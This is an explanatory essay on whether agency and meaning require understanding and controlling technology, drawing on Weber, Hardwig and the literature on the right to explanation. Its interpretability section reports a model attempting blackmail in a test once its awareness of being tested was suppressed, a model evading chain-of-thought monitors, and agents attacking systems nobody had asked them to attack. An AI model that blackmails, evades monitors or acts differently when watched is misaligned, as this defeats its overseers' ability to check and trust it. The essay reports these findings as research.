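# Do human agency and meaning depend on understanding and controlling our technology?

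## The question and the argument behind it

Philosophers and social scientists have asked for more than a century what happens to people who live among machines they do not understand. The German sociologist Max Weber (1919) used the example of a streetcar in *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave in Munich in 1917. A passenger who is not a physicist has no idea how the car starts moving, and he does not need to know, because he can rely on its behaviour and plan his day around it. Weber added that a member of a society without such machines knows incomparably more about his own tools. He concluded that the growth of science had not given ordinary people a better understanding of the conditions they live under.

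On Weber's account, streetcar passengers who don't know how the car works believe they could find out at any time if they wished. They believe that no mysterious forces move it and that people can, in principle, master everything by calculation. Weber called this condition disenchantment (in German, *Entzauberung*, roughly "the removal of magic"). A disenchanted passenger stays ignorant because it is convenient, and could go and ask somebody at the depot who knows how the car works.

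The belief was true for the streetcar. For money it was doubtful even then, as Weber half admitted when he bet that almost every economist in the hall would give a different explanation of how money buys things, and why it buys sometimes more and sometimes less. For advanced AI, the developers themselves report that they do not know how it works. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand their own AI systems. He called this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He explained that an ordinary program does what it does because a programmer wrote that behaviour in. The makers of a generative AI system, such as one that produces text or images, choose its general design, data and training method, but its inner workings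 emerge from the training as billions of numbers.

The ignorance is only partial, since by the time of that essay Amodei's colleagues had identified more than 30 million "features", internal patterns that match concepts people can recognise, in one mid-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject, because Anthropic hopes that explaining AI decisions will give it an advantage in the market. Still, a company head gains little by saying publicly that he does not understand his own product, which makes the admission easier to believe.

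In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) had already discussed this ignorance in light of Weber's diagnosis. They focused on deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, in which a many-layered network finds patterns in large amounts of data. Deep learning is calculation on a vast scale, as Weber expected of a disenchanted world, but experts cannot fully explain why the calculations succeed. Campolo and Crawford collected remarks in which researchers spoke of magic and alchemy, and warned that such talk helps to shield the makers of these systems from responsibility for what the systems do to people.

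If the passenger's belief is false, he can still count on the system as long as it keeps behaving as it has. But if it behaves strangely, nobody at the depot can tell him whether it will do so again, and if it harms him, there may be nobody who can tell him why. He has also lost an option he never used, though it is debatable whether that is a loss at all.

Weber's belief was about what people could learn, so the fact that nobody knows today does not refute it. Some of the researchers whom Campolo and Crawford quote expect a theory of deep learning to arrive in time. Campolo and Crawford reply "Perhaps", but add that the systems act on people now. Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable way of examining the inside of AI models within five to ten years. Waiting will help only if the ignorance is temporary, and in that case how quickly people adopt the technology matters a good deal.

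### The terms, and a Sunday drive

Take a man who drives to see his elderly father every Sunday and follows the directions of a navigation app on his phone.

Agency is the capacity to form aims and bring about outcomes by acting on them. The man wants to be at his father's door by noon, sets off and gets there. He would have shown much the same agency by taking a taxi.

Autonomy requires more than agency. It means governing one's life by one's own values and reasons. The man has it if he goes because he cares about his father and would stand by that reason on reflection. Suppose instead that the app's suggestions and special offers had gradually turned his Sundays into outings he would never have chosen. He would still have agency, because he would still be forming aims and reaching them, but he would have less autonomy.

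Understanding can mean several things. The man has operating knowledge, meaning he knows how to use the app and what to expect of it. He probably lacks mechanistic understanding, which is knowledge of how a system's parts produce what it does. He may or may not be able to get an explanation of a decision, such as which factors led the app to take him off the motorway this morning and what would have kept him on it. A system is opaque to whoever lacks such understanding or explanation, which may be the user, the expert or everyone.

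Control is the power to make a system's behaviour follow one's aims, whether by steering it, vetoing what it does, correcting it or leaving it. The man can tell the app to avoid toll roads, refuse a turn, report a blocked street or switch the phone off. Switching it off is only a real option if he can still find the way without it. People often have control without understanding, or the reverse. The man controls the app without understanding how it works, while a traffic engineer stuck in the same jam may understand the jam perfectly and be unable to move.

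Meaning in life is what makes a life worthwhile, apart from how pleasant it is. A son's visits to his father may be dull, and his father may no longer recognise him, but the visits may still be among the things that make the son's life worth living. Psychologists study the sense of meaning, which they divide into coherence (one's life makes sense), purpose (it has a direction) and mattering (it counts for something).

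A passenger in the full sense is someone carried by a system that he or she neither understands nor controls. The man on his Sunday drive is not yet one, because he can at least decide not to take a turn.

### Three ways to depend, at two levels

Saying that meaning or agency "depends" on understanding and control could mean three things. Understanding and control might be part of what meaning or agency is (constitutive dependence), they might produce it (causal dependence), or they might protect it (instrumental dependence).

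The claim that the worth of those Sunday visits depends on the driver's control over his route can be read in three ways. As a constitutive claim, it looks false, because an hour with his father is worth no less when a phone chose the route. As a causal claim, it can only be settled by evidence, since drivers who find their own way might arrive in better spirits or might only arrive later. As an instrumental claim, it is quite plausible. The app may fail, or its owner may start routing drivers past shops that pay for the traffic, and a man who can find his own way will still reach his father.

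By contrast, the constitutive reading holds for orienteering, a sport in which runners find their way across country with a map and compass. Finding the way is the sport itself, so a phone that did it for the runner would spoil the sport.

If control only protects agency and meaning, a safety inspector, a rival app or a law against hidden advertising may protect them just as well. But if agency and meaning partly consist in having control, nobody else can exercise it on a person's behalf.

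Understanding and control can also differ between a person and their society. The streetcar passenger didn't understand something that his society understood well. A society can also control what none of its members controls alone, as when voters and legislators set vehicle safety rules that no single driver could impose. Conversely, every driver in a town may be free to switch off the app while the town as a whole has lost its say over which streets fill with cars.

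Weber's larger theory of modern life applies to both levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Max Weber* describes his view as deeply ambivalent. Predictable laws, offices and markets increase people's freedom by helping them pursue their chosen ends in a complicated society. But the same institutions reduce freedom when they turn a person into a cog in a machine. So when a society gains more control over its affairs, its members can end up with more control over their own lives or with less.

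### The argument

The worry about living as a passenger can be set out as an argument with four premises.

- **P1.** Leading one's own life requires being able to understand and influence what shapes it.
- **P2.** A meaningful life requires leading one's own life.
- **P3.** Technology, and AI above all, shapes lives while becoming harder to understand and influence.
- **P4.** Slower deployment would let understanding and control catch up.
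- **Conclusion.** Companies and governments should deploy AI no faster than people can come to understand and control it.

P1 is appealing because acting rationally takes some knowledge of causes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Weber, to act rationally is to act on reflection about the probable consequences. A person who cannot foresee where any of his choices will lead is hardly leading his life. But the streetcar passenger foresees quite well where the car will take him, so P1 must specify how much understanding, of what kind, and how much influence a person needs. Three sections test P1: "How much of a technology a person needs to understand", "Decisions about a person that nobody can explain" and "What control is, and whether a kind master takes it away".

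P2 is a claim about value. *An existential philosophy of technology*, a 2020 blog essay, lists self-rule among the marks of a valuable human life, along with creativity, compassion, reflectiveness and the ability to grow. This gives P2 some support, but not enough, since a life might lack self-rule and still be rich in the others. Weber himself came to the subject of meaning differently, through Tolstoy's idea that a peasant of the past could die having had enough of life, but a civilised person never can, because there is always further progress to come. If that threatens meaning, it would still do so even if everyone understood the technology they used.

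"Alienation from tools and devices" is relevant to both P1 and P2, because a person may use a device well and still be unable to make his relation to it his own. The sections that test P2 directly are "Whether a meaningful life requires achievement of one's own", "The case that a meaningful life needs limits to control" and "What psychology has found about control, coherence and meaning".

P3 is the most factual premise. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He argued that, left unchecked, this "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

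In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. By contrast, he says, AI models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Researchers' knowledge of AI models has grown, as the millions of features show. "Harder to understand" in P3 is therefore defensible only in a relative sense, meaning that the systems are outgrowing our understanding even as it improves. The sections "What studies of automation and AI use have found" and "Whether a society can still steer itself" examine whether users and societies are in fact losing understanding or control.

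The debate over P4 has moved quickly, and Amodei's position has moved with it. In 2025 he wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it". By November 2026 he also wanted to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the time gained would go to better day-to-day operations at the companies, testing, aligning AI systems with human values, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside them.

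This is close to P4 but not the same claim. Pace can mean the speed at which AI capabilities improve, the speed at which companies release them (deployment) or the speed at which they spread through society (diffusion). Amodei asks for slower growth in capabilities. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds rival models, came nearer to P4. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his reply that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

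P4 also assumes people would learn something while they waited. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. If some lessons come only from wide use, slower deployment could delay the understanding it was meant to allow. "How quickly advanced AI should be deployed" deals with this premise.

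The conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone. P1 concerns a person and his own life, but the understanding promised in P4 would come first to researchers and regulators. If the engineers at a few companies learned exactly how their models work, the man on his Sunday drive would know no more than before. The argument therefore also needs the claim that some people's understanding can substitute for everyone else's, just as the passenger once relied on what the people at the depot understood. This claim is easier to believe if understanding matters as a means of protection than if it is part of leading one's own life.

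The conclusion is also a recommendation, so it depends on a judgement about the harm that following it could do. Amodei argues for slowing down mainly because of the danger of catastrophe, and hardly at all because of the meaning of life. He mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. "What the arguments and evidence support" returns to whether anything in P1 to P4 can outweigh a delay in such cures.

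## How much of a technology a person needs to understand

The owner of a refrigerator knows where to set the dial, that the door should stay shut and roughly how long milk will last. This operating knowledge is enough for keeping milk. Mechanistic understanding would include knowing that a fluid absorbs heat as it evaporates in pipes inside the cabinet, and that a compressor then squeezes the vapour until it turns back into liquid and releases the heat into the kitchen. Few owners know this, and they don't need to. They also have little need for explanations of decisions, because a refrigerator doesn't make decisions about them. But they do need to know whom to call if it breaks down and whom to hold responsible if it catches fire.

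Knowing whom to turn to can make up for a good deal of ignorance about a technology. A parent who takes a child for a vaccination knows which disease the vaccine protects against and which side effects to watch for, and leaves the rest to immunologists. If the child catches the disease anyway, nobody may be able to explain why it was this child, and doctors can often say only how common such cases are. But the parent can still ask a doctor, and the manufacturer and regulator are accountable for the vaccine.

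Banks use a number called a credit score to judge whether a customer will repay a loan, and the explanation of the decision matters most to the customer. Customers know that paying bills on time helps. The formula would mean little to most of them, and the companies that produce the scores tend to keep it secret. A customer who is refused a loan wants to know what counted against her and what would have got her the loan, and some laws require the bank to tell her. She also needs to reach someone who can correct a mistake.

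A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, does worse on all four counts. Anyone can learn to use one in minutes, but operating knowledge includes knowing what to expect, and a model's performance is hard to predict. The same model may solve a hard math problem and then invent a reference to a book. Nobody fully understands the mechanism. If a user asks the model to explain its answer, the explanation will be fluent but may be false. Earlier research found that when a model adds two numbers, the method it describes has little to do with how it reached the sum, as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) note in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of outside opinions on a study by Anthropic. The user knows which company to complain to, but the company's engineers may be unable to explain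 why the model gave a particular answer.

### Relying on what one does not understand

If P1 required people to understand how everything that shapes their lives works, hardly anyone would ever have led a life of their own. Bakers raised bread with yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive, and sailors steered by compass without a theory of magnetism.

The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911) that civilization advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. He was discussing algebraic notation, which, when it is good, lets mathematicians carry out by eye steps that would otherwise take thought. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which a commander has to save for the decisive moment. On this view, the refrigerator owner's ignorance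 helps her because it leaves her free to think about something else. But somebody had thought through the rules of algebra before schoolchildren began to apply them without thinking, so Whitehead's remark gives less support to relying on operations that nobody has thought through.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that such reliance on other people's knowledge is often rational as well as convenient. He began by listing things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine checking any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to check them all.

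Suppose Anna has good evidence for a claim, and Ben has none but has good reason to think Anna has investigated it properly. Hardwig holds that Ben then has a good reason to believe the claim, though an odd one, because it is evidence about Anna and does not strengthen the case for the claim itself. Ben's belief can be rational even if he could never carry out Anna's inquiry, judge her evidence or understand it. Hardwig argues that anyone who denies this must accept the paradox that the more a culture knows, the less rational its members are, since each of them can check a smaller share of that knowledge.

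Hardwig concluded that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself, though he expected many philosophers to dislike the idea. A patient who reads up on his symptoms and diagnoses himself will usually end up with a worse belief than one who trusts a doctor. The patient may raise objections, but he has to let the doctor judge whether they are any good. Hardwig allowed exceptions. A layman may refuse to defer if he has reason to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. If the experts disagree, he should suspend judgement where he can.

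Experts are in much the same position. Hardwig's example was a physics article with 99 authors that reported how often a certain kind of subatomic particle appears in collisions. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The team then split into five groups to analyse the data and measured some 300,000 events. One author told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Hardwig added that many authors on such a team will not even know how it arrived at a given number in the article. He thought this left two possibilities. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it or even fully understanding it, or the knowledge belongs to the group and to none of its members.

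This is the strongest objection to P1, though it concerns belief, and believing rationally is only part of leading a life. Hardwig conceded that deferring to experts undermines a person's intellectual autonomy, but added that he could choose where to be independent. A woman who learns everything she can about her own illness and nothing about her car seems to be leading her life as fully as one who does the reverse. P1 would be unreasonable if it required her to understand both, as well as the power grid and the money she uses.

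In Hardwig's argument, Ben may rely on Anna, and Anna on somebody else, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. Weber's streetcar passenger met this condition without thinking about it, because people at the depot understood how the streetcar worked.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people would deny that they are like Ben, at least when it comes to everyday objects, because they feel that they know how something like a zip works. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments testing this feeling. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the same effect, describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, including a zip and a can opener. Then they wrote a step-by-step causal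 explanation of four of them, answered a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could get right, and read an expert's explanation. Afterwards they rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and other researchers have since found it in children and in experts. It is more specific than ordinary overconfidence. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots or of facts such as national capitals, and they judged their operating knowledge, such as how to cook pasta, fairly well.

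One possible reason people overestimate their understanding of a device is that they mistake knowing how to use it for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of somebody who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. That person wants to know which button to press and has no interest in radio waves. Because the same words serve for both questions, a person who can answer the easy one may feel that she has answered the hard one. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining one thing can also expose the illusion of understanding another, unrelated thing. Some of the fall in people's ratings of their own understanding may therefore come from a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap.

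Still, if adults who have used zips all their lives cannot explain them, AI can hardly take away an understanding of their surroundings that they never had. In *Folkscience*, Keil (2003) described people as having a skeletal framework of expectations about how things work, which they supplement by judging who else knows more and relying on them. His account fits Hardwig's very well.

The experiments tested only people who live among factory-made goods, so they do not address Weber's comparison with societies whose members understood their own tools far better. But people lost any such understanding long before AI, when they began using goods like zips and refrigerators. They could also regain it, since a curious person can work out how a zip closes by examining one for ten minutes. If AI takes away something new, it is this possibility of finding out how a tool works.

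Experts cannot meet a standard of complete understanding either. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, because only a being who knew every variable and condition could give a full one. AI developers, who do not fully understand their models, are therefore in the same position as doctors and meteorologists. Their understanding should be judged by whether it is enough for the ways people use the models.

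AI could make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people partly believe they know whatever they could easily look up, and that they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source. A chatbot that confidently explains anything on request could encourage both errors, though this is a prediction rather than a finding. If it is right, people will understand less than they think and have fewer chances to notice.

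### Whether AI breaks the chain of experts

A defender of P1 can accept everything Hardwig said about refrigerators and reply that AI fails his condition, because the experts that laypeople rely on have nobody to rely on themselves.

This reply uses terms from the philosopher Vincent Müller's *Deep Opacity in AI* (2025). A system has shallow opacity when the people it affects do not know what it does, standard black-box opacity when the analysts do not know either, and deep opacity when the analysts cannot possibly know what it might do. Müller is concerned with justification. People cannot give informed consent to the use of their data if they do not know what a system does with it, and analysts who do not know either cannot guarantee that the data will stay anonymous.

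Most passengers didn't understand how the streetcar worked, but experts did. Language models are at least black boxes, so the experts on whom everyone else ultimately relies seem to lack the understanding they are expected to have.

Yet a chain of experts only needs to end in good evidence for the claim people are relying on, usually that the technology works and does little harm. Nobody in the chain has to understand the mechanism. When Edward Jenner began vaccinating against smallpox in 1796, nobody knew what a virus was, but he had evidence that people who had caught cowpox did not later catch smallpox, which was what mattered to parents. A patient can likewise consent to a treatment whose mechanism is unknown, provided that somebody can tell her the risks. AI developers have a great deal of evidence of this kind, since they test their models at length before releasing them.

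Tests of an AI model are weaker evidence than trials of a vaccine, because a language model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested, while smallpox behaves the same way whether or not anyone is running a trial. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study from Anthropic by Gurnee and colleagues, showed this dependence and presented a new way to read some of what happens inside a model.

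A language model processes text through a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated how a small change in those numbers would alter the words the model goes on to produce, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. For each word in the model's vocabulary, this gave them a pattern of numbers that on average makes the word more likely to come up later. They can use this "Jacobian lens" (a Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities) to turn the model's state at any moment into a list of the words it is disposed to produce, including words it never produces.

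The patterns affect the model's answers. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced its pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered six instead of eight. At any time the model holds a few dozen concepts in this form, which make up less than a tenth of its internal activity. This arrangement emerged in training without anyone designing it. When the researchers removed it, the model still wrote fluently, but its performance on problems with several steps dropped to almost nothing.

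In another experiment, the researchers used the lens while testing Claude Sonnet 4.5's conduct as an email assistant. The model found messages showing that an executive was having an affair and planning to shut it down. It never tried blackmail, but the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words and reran the test, the model attempted blackmail in some runs, though not in the large majority. Someone who saw only the original results would have thought the model somewhat safer than it was.

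Looking inside a model can supply evidence that ordinary testing cannot, and by 2026 developers could partly do so. Gurnee and colleagues report that some of the lens's word lists make no sense to them, and they do not know whether these lists are noise or something real that they fail to recognise. The lens picks out single words, so it may miss an idea that no single word expresses. The researchers also do not know what causes a concept to enter the set. They do not claim that watching these patterns is enough to catch bad behaviour, because a habit that training has reinforced strongly enough might bypass those patterns altogether.

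The outside experts Anthropic invited to comment were impressed but had reservations. Neel Nanda, who leads a team doing similar research at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on another developer's model. In his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, he writes that he expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting what to investigate. He does not expect it to reliably flag everything important, and adds that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar". Four researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious write in the same collection that the systems' internal workings "routinely surprise" the companies that build them.

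Developers can also use an easier method, reading the chain of thought that a model writes for itself while it works on a problem. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, a model released that September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in a secret code and judged Astra better behaved overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. Even so, the company concluded that developers need ways of checking a model that do not depend on its chain of thought. A year earlier, OpenAI researchers, including the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had called this means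 of oversight "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

These results come from different companies and models, so they do not show a single trend, but they suggest that "nobody understands AI" is too strong. The chain ends with people who have many test results and a partial understanding of how the models work inside, and who say this is not enough to rule out dangerous behaviour. Deep opacity remains unproven, and each new method of reading a model counts against the idea that analysts cannot possibly know what is going on in it. But Müller's definition is about what a model might do in a situation nobody has tried, which is harder to know than what it is doing now.

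There are also reasons to trust this chain a little less than the one behind a vaccine. Most of the people who can inspect the leading models work for the companies that sell them, and Hardwig considered that kind of interest a good reason not to defer. AI also does some of the checking. When Gurnee and colleagues measured whether a new training method had made a model more honest, another language model did the grading. An expert who relies on one model's assessment of another has begun to defer too, and Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that experts should keep judging the evidence for themselves even if laypeople should defer.

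### The understanding that agency could require

Knowing how to operate a technology has the strongest claim to being necessary for agency. Nobody can use a device to pursue an aim without some idea of what it will do, so the dependence is constitutive. Dustin Gray's master's thesis *Technical Difficulties* (2020) describes Jill, a housewife who has to find a job after her husband loses his. Her interview goes well until the employer asks whether she can use a computer. Gray presents her as a victim of technology, and maintains that people who do without modern devices have more autonomy than those who use them. But Jill needs a few weeks of practice with a computer, and learning how semiconductors work would not help her get the job.

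For an ordinary user, mechanistic understanding of a technology is valuable as a means to other ends, and someone else's understanding will usually serve as well as her own. How much anyone needs depends on how well the technology's past behaviour predicts its future behaviour. A refrigerator that has kept milk cold for ten years will probably do so tomorrow, so its owner can rely on it even if every engineer who understood it has retired. A language model's past behaviour is a less reliable guide, because the model can behave differently depending on the wording of a request or signs that somebody is testing it, and because companies keep replacing one model with the next. Its users therefore depend more on people who understand how it works inside.

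When a system is used to make decisions about people, as credit scoring is, explanations of those decisions matter to their agency, because they cannot act to change an outcome if they have no idea what produced it. A refrigerator is not used to make decisions about people, so its users do not need such explanations.

P1 is therefore more plausible in a weaker form. To lead her own life, a person needs to know what to expect of the things she relies on, and she needs to be able to turn to someone who has good evidence that they will keep behaving that way. Someone who asks a language model for a soup recipe does well by this standard, since she has cooked before and can taste the soup. If she lets the model run her business accounts overnight, she is relying on evidence that its developers describe as incomplete.

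## Decisions about a person that nobody can explain

A 32-year-old woman who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account asks her bank for a loan to open a bakery. The bank runs her application through a machine-learning model and turns her down. This example, except for the bakery, comes from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a paper about how people interpret explanations of a model's decisions.

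Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan without telling her why. She could save more, look for a better-paid job or wait until she is older, but she can't tell which of these, if any, would help. So she can't weigh two years of saving against other uses of the money.

Now suppose the bank adds that it would have approved the loan if she had had $10,000 in her account and everything else had been the same. She is $6,000 short. Saving that would take 24 months at $250 a month, or 12 months at $500 a month, which she could manage by moving in with her sister. She might also decide that the bakery isn't worth a year of living with her sister. If the bank also tells her that an income of $58,000 would have been enough with the balance she had, she can consider a manager's job that pays $8,000 more but takes up her evenings.

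A counterfactual explanation states how the facts would have had to differ for a decision to go the other way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a loan applicant earned £30,000 and would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. They thought that several counterfactuals would often help more than one, since the smallest change that would reverse a decision is not always the most useful. These figures don't show the applicant how the model works, but she can make her plans without knowing that.

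### Planning around a decision

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, bases a three-premise argument on the difference between the applicant who knows what to change and the one who doesn't.

1. To shape their lives, people have to prepare for the important decisions that others will make about them, and so they need to know what would change the outcome.
2. To know what would change an outcome is to have a causal explanation of it.
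3. People subject to an opaque algorithm lack such an explanation.
4. So when institutions use opaque algorithms for life-changing decisions, they undermine people's autonomy.

The premise about causal explanation relies on a standard philosophical account of causes. Roughly, one thing causally explains another if changing the first, while leaving other causes alone, goes with a change in the second or in its probability. On this account, someone who knows that turning a knob makes a radio louder has a causal explanation of the loudness, even if he knows little about amplifiers. Vaassen defines opacity as the lack of access to such explanations, which makes the third premise true by definition. It is still an open question how many real systems are opaque in this sense, and to whom. Some are too complex for anyone to explain. But Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What we informationally owe each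 other*, point out that others are opaque because of patents or trade secrets, or because someone deliberately obscured them. In those cases, there may be someone who is able to explain the system but unwilling to do so.

Vaassen argues that opacity would be a problem even if an algorithm had no other flaws. He imagines GOV-1, a system that selects candidates for all government jobs. It is fair, and it picks better candidates than any team of humans or rival program. Rejected applicants can demand that someone else review their case, and the government takes responsibility for mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who hopes to work for the government can't tell whether to aim for high grades or an exchange year, or whether she should have stayed in the student union instead of taking extra mathematics. She also can't sensibly weigh the career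 against friendships, a family or learning the sitar, because she doesn't know what she would have to give up for it.

She primarily loses agency. With something as large as a career, she also loses some autonomy, because governing one's own life includes choosing among its main aims with some idea of what each demands. One objection is that people live with many large uncertainties they can't do anything about. A farmer can't change the weather, and few would call him less autonomous for it. The best reply is that, unlike the weather, GOV-1 was used because someone chose it, and they could have chosen a procedure that left applicants better able to prepare.

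The most obvious objection is that human decisions are opaque too. Vaassen takes it from Zerilli and colleagues, who observed that people rely on judges and committees without knowing how their brains work. He replies that he holds people and algorithms to the same standard. If a committee tells a candidate that her references were weak, she knows what to change, and a description of the members' neurons would add nothing useful. A list of which nodes fired in a neural network would be just as useless to the loan applicant.

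People's stated reasons can also be wrong. Committee members with an unconscious bias against foreign-sounding names will sincerely give some other reason for rejecting a candidate. A model is easier to check, because its owner can submit the same application a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and record which changes alter the result. A loan officer wouldn't agree to be tested this way. Vaassen favours methods of this kind, which study only a model's inputs and outputs. The objection is therefore some reason to ask more of committees, but it doesn't excuse algorithms.

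### True explanations that mislead

Even a true counterfactual can mislead. The bank's statement was about a woman of 32 with $10,000. If the applicant saves $250 a month, she will be 34 when she reaches $10,000. She will naturally assume that being two years older makes no difference, and that $11,000 would do at least as well as $10,000. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* warns that such assumptions can fail when the model is complex. She could save for two years and be refused again.

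*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) argues that a single counterfactual also leaves out a great deal. In its example, Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate with an income of $32,000, learns that the bank would have accepted him if his income were $35,000. He still doesn't know how much his age or degree counted, or what income he would need if either were different.

Vaassen also takes seriously a problem raised by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Programs that generate counterfactuals often look for the "minimal" change, but a change that is small in the data may be large in someone's life. One person may find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move to another postal district, while another may find moving easier. Vaassen concludes that people need a choice of realistic routes to a different decision, and that each route should work in a wide range of circumstances.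 He sees no use in discovering that a Twitter name without numerals slightly improves the chances of one narrow group of lawyers. He thinks that whether current methods can find the robust patterns is an open empirical question, to be settled case by case.

A bank could also give a loan applicant some influence over the outcome without anyone understanding the model any better. If the bank promised to lend to her if she reached $10,000 within the next two years, she could rely on that figure.

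### Speaking up inside an institution

If the bank explained that it would have lent to the applicant at age 40, she could do little except wait eight years, but she might well want to object. Vredenburgh's argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) covers this case because it bases the right on "informed self-advocacy", a person's ability to represent her interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution.

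Vredenburgh illustrates its absence with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's novel *The Trial*. The authorities arrest him on his thirtieth birthday and execute him a year later without ever telling him the charge. He can't adjust his conduct to rules he doesn't know, which is the loss that concerns Vaassen. He also can't show that the court has made a mistake, and he has no say in the rules. Vredenburgh connects planning with the power to correct mistakes. It makes little sense to spend years qualifying for something if a clerical error can cancel the result and nobody will correct it.

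Because of this broader purpose, she argues that an institution owes people its general rules, the main reasons for them, and facts about what generally causes the outcomes they reward, but not a counterfactual about each decision. Her example is an algorithm that the Australian government used to detect welfare overpayments, which spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $26,000 in six months and claims benefits for the other six, when he earns nothing. The algorithm would treat him as earning $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so he would seem to have claimed money he wasn't entitled to. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could see what had gone wrong and contest their debts without a detailed account of their own case.

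A published rule is of little use to someone who can't understand it, so Vredenburgh adds a right to free expert help. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices of "failure to cooperate". Previously, they could have called a caseworker to find out which form or signature was missing. A state senator complained that they now had nobody to call. The caseworker had filled the same role as a doctor who can answer questions from the parent of a vaccinated child.

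Vredenburgh also considers whether a person who has evidence of unfair treatment still needs an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, but most people with so little evidence would not have known there was anything to complain about, because nobody would have told them what the test was for and why it was supposed to matter.

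The right applies only to institutions that people can't realistically avoid and to high-stakes decisions, including credit, schooling and some decisions at work. Vredenburgh would rule out an opaque procedure that imposes serious harms or withholds what people are entitled to if they have no chance to learn how to comply with it. She accepts rougher explanations for decisions about other benefits. She also thinks that detailed explanations matter less where lenders use several different scoring models, since an applicant refused by one lender may be accepted by another. How detailed an explanation the woman with the bakery plan is owed therefore depends partly on how many banks there are and whether they all use the same scoring software.

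### When accuracy may be worth more

In an article in the *Journal of Business Ethics* (2026), Cordasco and Véliz reply that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and can be independently checked. They argue that these demands conflict with accuracy wherever the criteria for a good decision have to be discovered along the way. A pension office can state in advance who qualifies, but an editor can't state in advance what will make a first novel good. If she had to justify every choice by criteria that a rejected author could verify, she would probably choose worse books. Cordasco and Véliz accept that institutions may still owe people detailed explanations, but for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

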